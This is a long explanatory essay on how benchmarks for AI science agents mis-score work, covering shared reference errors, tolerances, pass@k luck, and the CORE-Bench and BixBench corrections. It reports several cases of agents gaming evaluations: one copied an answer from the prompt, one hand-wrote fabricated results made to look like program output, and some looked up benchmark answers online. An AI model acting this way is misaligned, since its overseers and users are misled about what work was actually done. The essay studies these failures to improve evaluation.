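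Benchmark builders often produce references in ways that can let a wrong workflow be marked correct, because the reference may share its error. The reference curves for the CAMB tasks in *Plausible but Wrong* came from running an existing solution in the same software that the agents used. Park and colleagues prepared their lithium reference by following the same written recipe that they gave the agent. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent can follow the recipe, but a mistake in the recipe would affect the reference and the agent's result equally. They also compared the agent's complete runs with published diffusion coefficients and found values in the same range, but the recipe came mainly from that publication, so the comparison wasn't fully independent.

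This causes a false pass only if the builder and the agent make the same mistake. That is more likely than it sounds, because they read the same manuals and different readers tend to misread them in the same way, as happened with the "com" mistake. A human expert would often avoid such a mistake, but a builder who asks an AI model to write the reference solution may well reproduce it.

None of these studies measured how often references contain such faults. An agent with the same fault as the reference passes, so scores can't reveal the fault. A laboratory measurement or a calculation in a different program could expose it.

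### Answers that the agent recalled or typed in

An agent can also pass without doing the calculation. The single-cell biology agents that answered 83% of their questions with no data relied largely on prior knowledge. Other agents find the answer during the test. CAISI, a US government centre run by NIST, calls it solution contamination when a model obtains information that improperly reveals the solution. According to NIST, the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking a single site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

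Not every benchmark has this weakness. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which simulates real laboratories, takes its tasks from public records that a model could have seen in training. When questioned without tools or data, Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the source's conclusion for none of the tasks and worked out the answer for only two, while Claude Fable 5.2 recalled one conclusion. *TwinLab-Bench* also changed the hidden truth in the simulated laboratory but kept the instructions the same, so that an agent relying on memory would give the old answer.

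Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tried to trace where agents' answers came from on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work in 11 fields, including medicine and finance. For each output value that matched the reference, they searched the record for its source, which could be a command the agent ran, a file or prompt it read, or text it typed itself. In unclear cases, an AI judge decided whether the task required a calculation, and an answer needed two of three votes to count as unearned.

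| Model | Passing runs examined | Passes with no traceable computation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16 | 3 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 | 10 |

Together, these make up 23 of the 93 passes, about a quarter. In one of the GPT-5.6 Sol passes, the task was to annotate a genetic variant. The agent was required to work out the value but copied it from the prompt, which happened to contain it. In another case, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 couldn't run the required program, so it wrote results by hand to resemble the program's output. The researchers read the records behind all 63 such verdicts for these two models, in failed runs as well as passes, and every verdict held up.

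The method can err in both directions. It will miss an invented value if the agent writes it into a script that prints it. When the researchers planted reference values in honest runs, the method caught 36 of 38 that had no source in the record but only 2 of 45 that a script had written. It may also flag a simple value that a capable model worked out correctly in its reasoning without running anything, which a specialist might accept. The verdicts don't show the agent's intent, but this makes little difference to the validity of a score because, as NIST points out, what matters is whether the agent's solution violated the evaluator's intent.

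Sediqin and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark's grader gave the same verdict when rerun, whether the agent's claim of success was true, and whether the result stayed in the same score band over five repeats. Of 84 recorded passes, 19 cleared all four checks. The other 65 were not necessarily false passes. Ten failed automatically because their graders could not run offline, and others failed because later attempts went worse, which doesn't mean the original run was unsound. The closest figure to a count of false passes is the 22 of the 84 that had no traceable computation, but this is a share of passes, whereas α is a share of unsound workflows.

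The results for newer models are mixed. Counting both passes and failures, 6% of the Claude Opus 5.5 runs examined and 43% of the Grok 4.7 runs had an unearned answer. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line computing tasks, 76 of 180 passes cleared all four checks, and the rest failed most often because of instability. Few of these tasks resemble a molecular simulation, so the rates may not carry over to scientific software. The difference between models is probably more useful, because it means false passes can change which of two models looks better.

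Evaluations outside science also mark flawed workflows as correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models on airline and retail customer service and found that 27% to 78% of recorded successes involved some breach of procedure, such as misstating company policy. Excluding those successes changed the ranking of the models.

### One lucky attempt among several

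Some benchmarks give an agent several attempts and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This is a fair measure if somebody can recognise the good attempt. It also gives an unsound workflow k chances to land on the right answer. If each attempt passes by luck with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one lucky pass is

1 − (1 − q)^k

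With σ = 0.7 and errors centred on the reference, a wrong answer has a 0.056 probability of passing a 5% tolerance. Over ten attempts, the probability that at least one wrong answer passes is 0.44. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, left purely multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k results. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts because flawed reasoning is more likely to reach a correct solution by chance when there are more attempts.

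It is a strong assumption that silent tool errors are independent from one attempt to the next. If an agent misreads the manual the same way every time, repeated attempts help little because they all have the same bias. Luck matters most when the errors vary from run to run, for example when the agent guesses the layout of a log file or picks a fitting range by eye.

Repeating a task can show how much luck may have contributed to a pass. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. In two of the chemistry settings tested by Ríos-García and colleagues, the probability that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts. Inconsistent results are a good reason to read the successful runs, though they don't prove those runs were unsound, since an agent may do the work properly on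 some attempts and badly on others.

One proposed remedy is to count a correct answer only if an AI judge also approves the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested such a measure on mathematics problems by corrupting the reasoning and the final answer separately. The judge's verdict on the reasoning depended partly on whether the final answer was right. The measure therefore adds little when most answers are right. Its average gap from ordinary pass@k shrank from 19.7 points to 4.1 between two generations of models.

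### Whether a right answer is enough

A sceptic could say that it matters little how an agent reached a right answer. Eulig accepts this for some uses. If a classifier will only ever see data like its test data, checking its outputs is enough, without investigating its mechanism.

The objection is also stronger when the grader is strict, and no agent passes a large and varied set of difficult numerical tasks by coincidence. A pass is better evidence of sound work when the agent is strong and α, the share of unsound workflows that pass, is low. Suppose the grader never fails sound work. If half of an agent's workflows are sound, 95% of its passes come from sound workflows when α is 0.05, but only 60% do when α is 0.68. If only 10% of its workflows are sound, the share falls to 69% at the lower α and 14% at the higher.

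However, this calculation covers only problems like those in the test. As the early-light measure showed, a method that was right by luck can fail when conditions change. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that when an agent reaches a correct answer while ignoring contrary evidence, its reliability on new problems is unknown. One of them, Kevin Jablonka, argues in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that scientists usually can't trust a result unless they trust the process behind it.

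Their data support this less clearly than their argument does. They found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs they analysed, but they counted any run with at least one instance, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind current ones. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as molecular simulation, where the best agents scored close to the maximum when the instructions spelled out the method. It was lower, at 60%, in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, where agents did worse. Perhaps much of the ignored evidence in the procedural tasks was redundant, and a specialist would have accepted the work anyway. A workflow can therefore be sound even if the agent ignored some evidence, and a reviewer has to judge whether that evidence should have changed the answer.

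A lucky answer is still sometimes useful. A battery engineer who can measure electrolytes in the laboratory can try several of an agent's suggestions and keep the one that works, however the agent arrived at it. An attacker who can test results could do the same.

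## When a sound workflow is marked wrong

A stricter grader passes fewer wrong answers, but it also fails more answers from sound workflows. Besides a narrow tolerance, these false fails can occur because the instructions omit a choice that the task's builders made, the grading script checks for something the instructions don't require, or a fault in the test computer makes the task impossible. All of these lower the score just as a lack of ability would, so an evaluator has to read the failed runs to identify the cause.

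### One analyst's choices

Many reference answers come from one person's analysis. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of biological data analysis built this way, using 53 completed analyses collected from bioinformatics experts, along with the data and code. A language model wrote questions about each analysis, and analysts approved, edited or rejected them. The agent gets the question and the data but not the original code, so it has to guess any choice the question leaves out.

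In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found several such choices in the reference programs. One question asks how gene length correlates with average gene activity, and the program first drops some genes because of their total activity. Another asks which genes differ in activity between a disease group and a control group, and the program also adjusts for sex. In a third case, the program removes two samples that the question never mentions. The analyst may have had a good reason to remove them, but the agent could not have known it.

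The instructions can also explicitly leave a choice open. LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench* describes a task on brain tissue in which the agent must find the cells within an "appropriate radius" of each immune cell and correlate their inflammation with the immune cell's activation. A human expert who saw only the task and the data had to choose the radius, how to divide a list of genes into two groups, and how to normalise the data. The expert's correlations were 0.14 at 90 weeks of age and 0.29 at 4 weeks, while the reference correlations were 0.32 and −0.17. The expert reached the same biological conclusion as the reference but would have failed the task.

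LatchBio had six experts attempt all 159 SpatialBench tasks, and they passed 94. New experts then tried the other 65 and passed 21. The remaining 44 tasks are not necessarily all faulty, because experts make mistakes too, especially when they have to solve five or six problems a day, as the first group did. As a control, the new experts also attempted ten tasks that somebody had already passed, and they failed two.

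Making these choices is arguably part of the skill, since a benchmark that spells out every step tests only whether the agent can follow instructions. The instructions can therefore leave out details that any competent specialist would fill in the same way. If specialists would reasonably differ, though, the grader has to accept all the reasonable answers or the instructions have to specify one.

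### Tolerances set from repeats of one method

Another SpatialBench task is to calculate the correlation between two genes in bone-rich tissue. The reference answer was 0.62 and the expert got 0.85, because the result depends heavily on how the analyst normalises the data. Both values support the conclusion that the genes are active together, but the tolerance was too narrow to include both.

This can easily happen when a builder sets the tolerance by repeating one analysis. The repeats show how much random noise that method has, but not how far its answer lies from those of other sound methods. Suppose the answers from sound workflows follow a normal distribution with spread τ, centred on the reference, and the grader allows a difference of t. The false-fail rate is then

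β = 2Φ(−t/τ)

If the reference is itself one analyst's answer, it is off-centre too, and the typical difference between two answers is larger by a factor of √2. With a tolerance of 5%, the rates are:

| Spread of sound answers (τ) | β, reference at the centre | β, reference from one analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.72 |

In Kumar and colleagues' benchmark, 8 of the 95 expert values were misses. If none of the eight was a mistake, a spread of about 2% would explain that number of misses.

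### The CORE-Bench case

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data, installs the software, runs the code and answers questions about the results. The builders explain in *CORE-Bench* (2024) that they ran each paper's code three times and accepted numbers inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a follow-up study, give the formula. For three runs it is

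mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3), or roughly mean ± 5s

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. If an accuracy varies with s = 0.5 percentage points, the grader allows about 2.5 points either way. But only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For a numerical answer that doesn't vary, the three runs are identical, s is zero and the interval has no width, so the agent has to match every digit. That might seem fair for a calculation without randomness, but the last digits can still differ between machines, and agents also round their answers. According to Anthropic, the grader penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

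Three runs can also miss randomness. Nadgir and colleagues describe a question whose answer was the same in all three of the builders' runs but changed when they ran the code again later. If an answer differs from the usual one in one run out of five, three runs will all give the usual answer about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

The faults became widely known in late 2025 through the benchmark's hardest version, which had 45 tasks. The CORE-Bench team had reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 with their own framework, CORE-Agent. A framework, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and carries out its commands. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the same model with Anthropic's framework, Claude Code, and it scored 78%. He also told the team about several grading errors.

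Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that in eight tasks, the grader had been too strict about tiny numerical differences or the question allowed more than one valid reading. Kapoor's team read Opus 4.5's answers to these tasks and marked all eight correct. They removed a ninth task because the paper's code needs a dataset from a web address that no longer works. These changes raised the score to 95%.

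| Framework | Grading | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Automatic | 42% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Automatic | 78% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95% | 42 of 44 |

The task counts follow from the percentages on the project's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, but they are inconsistent by one, since adding eight passes to 35 gives 43, not 42. Either one of the eight answers had already been marked as a pass, or the removed task had. In the second case, the grader had passed an answer to a task that was no longer reproducible.

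The faults were hard to see when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents scored only about 20%. Most runs failed early, often because the agent couldn't install compatible versions of the software, so few sound answers reached the grader. The hand check suggests that the grader failed about one sound run in six (β), so even a perfect agent would have scored only about 83%. At that rate, an agent that passed 9 of 45 tasks would have had about two false fails among its 36 failures. For Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, seven or eight of the ten failures were false. Stronger agents also found valid methods that the builders hadn't expected.

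### The framework's effect and the grader's

Anthropic's account mentions the grading faults and the new framework together and gives only the overall rise from 42% to 95%. The framework accounts for 36 of those 53 points, raising the score from 42% to 78%. Because the same grader scored both runs, this increase mostly reflects tasks that the agent actually completed only with the new framework. The new framework therefore raised the true rate θ, and the hand check corrected for β.

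The comparison between 42% and 95% is also uneven, because the team never regraded the runs behind the 42%. If the grader had failed one in six sound runs there too, the corrected score would have been about 51%.

No framework is best for every model. Kapoor reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code, whereas Opus 4.5 scored higher with Claude Code. On the corrected benchmark that Nadgir and colleagues built later, GPT-5.4 scored 95% with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51% with CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 100% compared with 92% with Claude Code. A low score from a single framework is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, even if the grader is perfect.

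Changing one thing at a time separates such effects. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a study of agents that build data pipelines, first upgraded the model while keeping the framework and benchmark the same, then corrected the benchmark and scored the agents again. Each step raised the score substantially.

### Graders that check for something else

ScienceAgentBench consists of 102 data-analysis tasks, each with written instructions, a reference program and a grading script. Its builders and nine subject experts had reviewed it several times before Tu and colleagues audited it with BenchGuard, which gives an AI model all the files for a task and asks it to look for contradictions between them. Tu and colleagues reported 12 defects, and the builders confirmed all of them.

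In one task, the instructions told the agent to analyse heart recordings in "ecg_1000hz.csv", but the reference program read "bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv". If an agent followed the instructions, its output would be compared with results from different data. Another task asked for a ranked list of drugs as SMILES strings, which describe a molecule's structure as text, but the grading script searched the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet". A correct list would always fail, and an agent that ignored the instructions and wrote names could pass.

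Anthropic describes a similar fault in tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Claude models stopped at the target and failed, while models that ignored the target did better.

Tu and colleagues suggest that reviewers overlook these contradictions because people who know the intended solution don't notice what the instructions omit. This seems plausible, since each file can look fine when a reviewer reads it on its own. But the audit doesn't show how many defects BenchGuard misses, because the 12 defects came from the audit itself.

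Correcting the defects changed scores only slightly. *D3-Gym* (2026) introduced a corrected version of the benchmark, on which Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 rose from 44.1% to 45.1%, a gain of one task, and Codex CLI with GPT-5.2 rose from 43.1% to 45.1%, a gain of two. If every defect had made its task impossible, and these tasks were otherwise of average difficulty, one would expect agents at this level to gain about five tasks. Some defects probably didn't affect the verdict, and some of the tasks were probably too hard for the agents anyway.

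In the corrected scores that Tu and colleagues list, every success rate rose, and only the share of programs that ran without errors fell. They write that the scores moved in both directions, but this doesn't show that the repairs removed false passes as well as false fails.

### Broken tools and missing data

A task can also become impossible after its builders finish it. Websites close, databases change their interfaces, and new versions of software behave differently. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks of web and desktop tasks had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The grader had rejected a good result in 10.7% of the runs, and the task or its environment was broken in 4.7%. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.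 In another, the search engine returned an error and then a CAPTCHA.

These aren't mainly scientific tasks, so the rates may not carry over to scientific software. The rates are also shares of failed runs, while β is the share of sound runs that are marked wrong. If all of an agent's passes are sound, the 10.7% rate implies a β of about 30% for an agent that passes 20% of its runs, but only 3% for one that passes 80%.

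A silent fault in the environment is harder to find than the battery task's visible failure, because the agent completes the work and only its answer differs from the reference. Nadgir and colleagues found that the answer to a CORE-Bench question about a classifier's accuracy depended on the software version. The benchmark's builders had used Python 3.6, and agents that ran the same code with Python 3.12 and newer libraries got a different number, so an agent may do everything properly and still fail.

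A run is harder to score when the tool returns incomplete records, as in Singh and colleagues' database example. The fail is technically deserved, but it shows little about what the agent could do with a working database. The evaluator should repair the tool and repeat the run instead of changing the mark to a pass. If the reference is missing the same records, an agent that fetches them all will be wrongly failed.

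Some agents also cope with a broken environment better than others. In one CORE-Bench task, the links to the data pointed to another run's folder, so the input folder was empty. An agent running GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the same framework noticed the bad links, repaired them and passed. The GPT-5.4 agent deserved to fail, although a fault in the test led to its failure.

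According to Anthropic, a task that a frontier model fails in all of many attempts is more likely to be broken than beyond the model's ability. That is a sensible reason to inspect the task, but not to delete it. The hardest tasks in a test of dangerous capabilities may have no passes because no model can do them yet.

### The revision of BixBench

Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) describes the largest of these corrections. Phylo makes Biomni Lab, an AI agent for biologists that scored 52.2% on BixBench. The company thought this score was too low given its users' experience, so it examined the failures. Some were real mistakes by the agent, such as confusing genes that had become more active with those that had become less active. Others came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. In one type of faulty reference, the analyst had applied a statistical program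 to already normalised data.

Phylo then sampled questions from the benchmark, removed some of the problematic ones and revised others with the help of domain experts. The resulting set, BixBench-Verified-50, has 50 questions, 17 of them revised. Reviewers changed only the question's wording in 13 of these, and both the question and the answer in the other four. Tu and colleagues identify 24 separate problems behind the changes, 21 of which were missing or ambiguous information. For example, one question didn't make clear whether "benign" genetic variants included "likely benign" ones. Another asked for an enrichment analysis, which tests whether certain groups of genes stand out, without naming which of two common methods to use.

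| Agent | Full BixBench | Verified 50 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 36.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 35.6 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5% | 65.3% | 25.8 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (GPT-5.2) | 38.5% | 61.3% | 22.8 |

Phylo concludes that many of the original failures were the benchmark's fault. The examples support this, but the rise in scores doesn't measure how much the benchmark was at fault. Changing 17 of 50 questions can raise the score on those 50 by at most 34 percentage points, and the top two agents gained more than that, so at least part of their gain must come from differences between the 50 questions and the full set. Measuring the effect of the revisions alone would require testing the agents on the same 50 questions before and after the changes.

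The revised questions also test something slightly different from the originals. One now specifies how flexible a fitted curve should be, and another names the program to use. An agent that would have made a bad choice on its own can now pass. Phylo tried to limit this by leaving out details that a competent expert should be able to fill in.

Phylo's commercial interest is another reason for caution, because its own agent came first on both versions and increased its lead over Claude Code from 13 points to 23. The wider lead isn't in itself evidence of bias, since an agent that does more sound work gains more when a grader stops rejecting sound work. Phylo also published the questions and a list of the changes, so others can check them.

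Tu and colleagues used the 24 problems to test BenchGuard, and at least one of its five AI models found 20 of them. The whole audit cost less than $15 and also found five more possible faults that the experts hadn't corrected, including a grading script that removed a minus sign from the answer. Tu and colleagues describe the expert review as independent of BenchGuard, but four of the six list Phylo as an affiliation.

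### Whether regrading favours the model

Regrading tends to raise scores because evaluators mostly look at failures. Kapoor recommends manually checking the last tasks that agents still fail, which is how the team found the faults in CORE-Bench. Dong and colleagues note that their audit covered only failures, so they couldn't estimate how many passes were wrong.

The effect is easy to calculate. The measured rate is

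p = (1 − β)θ + α(1 − θ)

The first term counts sound workflows that pass, and the second counts unsound workflows that pass. If an evaluator corrects every false fail but doesn't check the passes, the score rises to θ + α(1 − θ). This score exceeds the true rate if there are any false passes and equals it otherwise. For example, if θ is 0.60, β is 0.20 and α is 0.30, the original score is 0.60, which matches the true rate because the two errors cancel. After the one-sided regrade, the score is 0.72.

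Some CORE-Bench tasks could also inflate scores. When Nadgir and colleagues inspected passes as well as failures, they found 15 tasks with errors and 20 in which an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper's results (four tasks had both problems). One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting program's default order of colours. Another required only counting rows in a file that came with the task. Although 20 tasks allowed a shortcut, the number of runs that passed by taking one may be much smaller.

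Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten. On the resulting 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 90%, compared with 95% after the earlier regrade. A one-sided regrade would produce a difference in this direction, but the change of tasks could also explain it, as could chance, given how few tasks there are.

To regrade fairly, reviewers should examine a random sample of both passes and failures using the same criteria, written beforehand, and ideally without knowing the original verdict or which model produced the run. It also helps to include some runs whose correct verdict is already known, to check how often the reviewers are wrong. LatchBio's control tasks similarly showed how often the experts made mistakes.

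Evaluators have to apply the same corrections to every model. On the CORE-Bench leaderboard, only Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has a hand-checked score. The next entry, Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code, has an automatic score of 62%. It trails the leader by 16 points when both scores are automatic, and by 33 when the leader's score is the corrected one. If evaluators widen a tolerance, they can regrade every model's saved answers. If they change the wording of a task, every agent has to attempt it again, because the saved answers respond to the old wording.

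Evaluators should remove a task only if the task itself is faulty, and they should remove it for every model, including those that passed it. They should also publish the scores before and after the change, with the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. A regrade that turns eight fails into passes and no passes into fails may be correct, but readers need to know whether anyone rechecked the passes.

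Who chooses the runs to inspect also matters. Carlini worked for the company whose model gained from the CORE-Bench regrade, although the benchmark's team checked the errors before changing the score. But in a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer that wants to avoid stricter safeguards benefits from a low score, so it has more reason to question the passes than the failures.

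## Designing tasks and graders that make fewer errors of both kinds

Many of the faults described so far arise when the task is written, so the task writer can prevent them. The reference answer is the first thing to get right, because an error in it affects every verdict the grader gives.

### The reference answer

A reference that comes from one analyst's work carries that analyst's choices. Two benchmarks from April 2026 avoid this in different ways.

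BioMysteryBench uses questions whose answers were established without analysing the data. In one question, the agent gets gene-activity data from two groups of samples and must work out which gene the experimenters had disabled in one group. In another, it must pick out a person's mother and father from a set of genomes. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) explains that the agent can use any software or database and that the grader checks only the answer. Two sound workflows may filter or normalise the data differently but should still identify the same gene, so unstated choices should cause few false fails.

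The drawback is that a fact can be true without leaving a trace in the data. Each question's author therefore had to submit a notebook showing that the data contained the signal, which is easier than finding it from scratch because the author knows where to look. Up to five experts then tried each question, and at least one of them solved 76 of the 99. The other 23 are those left after Anthropic removed four faulty questions that no expert had solved. If no model solves one of these 23 either, nobody can be sure it has a solution.

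Grading by the answer alone also lets lucky workflows through, and repeated runs give some indication of how often. Anthropic ran each model five times on every question and looked at how reliably it solved the questions that it solved at least once:

| Model | Questions | Solved in 4 or 5 attempts | Solved in only 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Solved by an expert | 86% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Solved by no expert | 44% | 44% |
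| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Solved by an expert | 75% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Solved by no expert | 22% | 56% |

Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, did this analysis, and Anthropic's researchers thought it held up. The model attributed the unreliable successes to luck, but inconsistent results don't prove luck. The numbers for the hard questions are also small. Opus 4.6 was right in 27 of 115 attempts at them (23.5%), and with that total the 44% can only mean four questions out of nine.

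Lucky guesses are easier to limit when writing a question than to detect afterwards. One of the benchmark's questions has about 20,000 human genes as possible answers, so a blind guess almost never succeeds. Another is about which organ a tissue sample came from, and a blind guess at that has a fair chance.

*GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 103 tasks, mostly in genetics, that uses simulated data instead. Simulation lets task writers plant specific problems in the data and then test whether only one answer is defensible.

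One of them concerns cholesterol in 520 people invited to a laboratory visit for a study. The agent must find which of 60 genetic variants is most strongly associated with cholesterol, how much each copy adds, and the group's average cholesterol, all as they would be without medication. The laboratory values are misleading because statins have lowered them in some people and people with high cholesterol were more likely to attend. Two of the variants also have faulty readings. An agent that corrects for these problems finds that each copy adds 9.96 milligrams per decilitre.

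The simulation used an effect of 10.8. Chance variation among the 520 people shifted the estimate, so the intended analysis of these files gives 9.96. Li and Ho grade against that value, with a tolerance of 0.40. If they had graded against 10.8, the intended analysis would have failed.

They also ran 14 ablations, alternative analyses that each changed or skipped part of the intended one. Three left out only unnecessary measurements when correcting for statins, and these passed with errors of up to 0.32. The other 11 skipped or mishandled a necessary step, and all of them failed, with errors of at least 0.67. Any tolerance between 0.32 and 0.67 would have sorted every analysis correctly.

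Even so, the task may fail some sound work. One of the two faulty variants has a p-value of 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ on the Hardy–Weinberg test, which compares how often each genotype occurs with how often it would occur under random mating. Li and Ho discard variants with p-values below 10⁻⁶, including this one. A geneticist who set the cutoff at 10⁻⁷ would keep it and report it as the strongest association, although under Li and Ho's own design rules, nearby reasonable cutoffs should lead to the same result. Making the simulated fault more obvious would solve this. The three alternative analyses that passed also closely resemble the intended one, so they are weak evidence of how the grader would treat a sound analysis of a different type.

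Known facts are the better choice when the task is to identify something. When the answer is a quantity, simulated data give the task writer more control, but they are tidier than real data, as Li and Ho acknowledge.

Neither approach helps much with a task like the lithium calculation, where the simulation itself produces the answer. For such a task, the writer can have two people or agents build the reference independently. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) shows that separate builds of the same model can give different results. In that study, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt an expert's published model of a welding workshop that makes foundations for offshore wind turbines. Each foundation took 4.84 working days in the published model and between 5.11 and 5.14 in three versions that the agent programmed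 from a written specification.

The researchers compared the models stage by stage and found an error in the expert's published model, which reserved the wrong crane during an assembly step. After they corrected the rule in both the model and the specification, the expert's model gave a figure of 4.98 days, and all nine models that agents built from the new specification agreed with it to within 0.4%. A grader that used the original published figure with a 5% tolerance would have failed the three versions that followed the specification literally and passed most of the models that agents had built in another program. Of the models built in that program, the ones closest to the published figure had approximated some of the rules.

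Agreement between two references is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may contain the same misreading of a manual. The second reference should therefore use different software if possible.

### The tolerance

Once a task has a reference answer, the task writer has to decide how far a submitted answer may differ from it. Suppose that answers from sound methods scatter around the reference with a spread of 0.15 in the natural logarithm, or about 15%, and answers from unsound methods with a spread of 0.7, or about a factor of two. The normal-error formula used earlier for false passes then gives the rates of both false passes and false failures. The last two columns show the scores a weak and a strong agent would get.

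| Tolerance | Sound work failed (β) | Unsound work passed (α) | Score if 20% of workflows are sound | Score if 80% are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 11% | 18% | 40% |
| 25% | 14% | 25% | 37% | 74% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 1% | 44% | 55% | 88% |
| Factor of two | about 0% | 68% | 74% | 94% |

With a 10% tolerance, the weak agent's score looks accurate only because false passes and false failures nearly cancel. Almost half of its passes come from unsound workflows. The same tolerance halves the strong agent's score. A factor-of-two tolerance barely affects the strong agent's score but makes the weak agent look almost as good as the strong one.

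No intermediate tolerance eliminates both kinds of error. If half of the workflows are sound, the tolerance that misjudges the fewest runs is about 31%, and it still misjudges 19% of them. Many unsound workflows produce answers close to the reference, and a grader that checks only one number can't distinguish these from sound ones.

The task writer can, however, reduce the scatter of the sound answers. If the scatter falls from 0.15 to 0.03, a grader with a 10% tolerance fails almost no sound answers, though it still passes 11% of unsound ones. Some of the scatter comes from conventions, such as units or the exact population an average refers to, and the instructions can specify these without giving away the method. Li and Ho write their tasks this way. When several methods would normally be defensible, they add a feature to the data that rules out all but one.

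Another part of the scatter is random noise, which a grader can average out if the agent submits a working model as well as a number. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's grader runs the agent's model and the reference model 100 times each. It passes the agent's model only if the 90% confidence interval for the relative difference lies entirely within the tolerance, which is 5% for quantities such as throughput and 15% for waiting times and queue lengths. They calibrated this rule so that a correct model passes at least 95% of the time. This is sounder than using an interval from three runs, as CORE-Bench does, but it is impractical for slow models, such as a lithium simulation that takes twelve hours per run.

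### Trying the grader on known work

The error rates in the table come from assumed spreads. To estimate the rates for a real task, the task's writer should run its grader on deliberately faulty workflows and on several sound ones that differ from each other.

The best faulty workflows repeat mistakes that agents have made. For the lithium task, these would include the "com" option, a 3-femtosecond time step and an analysis that treats wrapped positions as real ones. If the "com" mistake passed because the simulated box held too many ions, the task writer could use fewer ions or add another check. The sound workflows should come from specialists who haven't seen the reference, and at least one workflow should use a different program or method.

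Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial when they built *PaperBenchX*, a benchmark in which agents reproduce results from 93 scientific papers with specialist software. Before accepting a task, they graded successful, partly successful and invalid workflows to check that each got the score it should. Two independent experts then reviewed the task. The process took about ten hours of expert work per task, which is modest if the score will inform a decision about safeguards.

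Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira planted 45 defects, including wrong routes, units and capacities, in correct factory models. Comparison with the reference model detected 32 of them. The other 13 would have passed, though some may have had little effect on any result that mattered.

Planted faults are more useful for finding weak points in a grader than for estimating its error rate. The share that pass isn't a direct estimate of α, because agents make some mistakes far more often than others. In the same study, a set of extra checks caught 11 of the 45 planted defects but 16 of the 30 errors agents actually made. The rates differed mainly because 15 of the 30 were the same mistake, which one of the checks happened to detect.

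A few sound workflows can't prove much about β either. If n of them all pass, the highest false-fail rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all five sound workflows for a task pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate of sound workflows is still 45%, so the test would catch only a serious problem with the task. Across a benchmark of 100 tasks with three sound workflows each, the limit falls to 1% if all 300 pass. That figure is somewhat optimistic, since workflows for the same task tend to fail together.

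A trial can also uncover an ambiguous instruction. One of the factory tasks said that demand had doubled, but the model supplied with it already included the increase. All nine attempts, by agents running on two AI models, doubled the demand again. The researchers counted these as nine of the 30 errors, although they call the instruction ambiguous. Under the definitions used here, some of the nine may be false fails, because a competent engineer might well have read the task the same way.

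### Checks on more than the main answer

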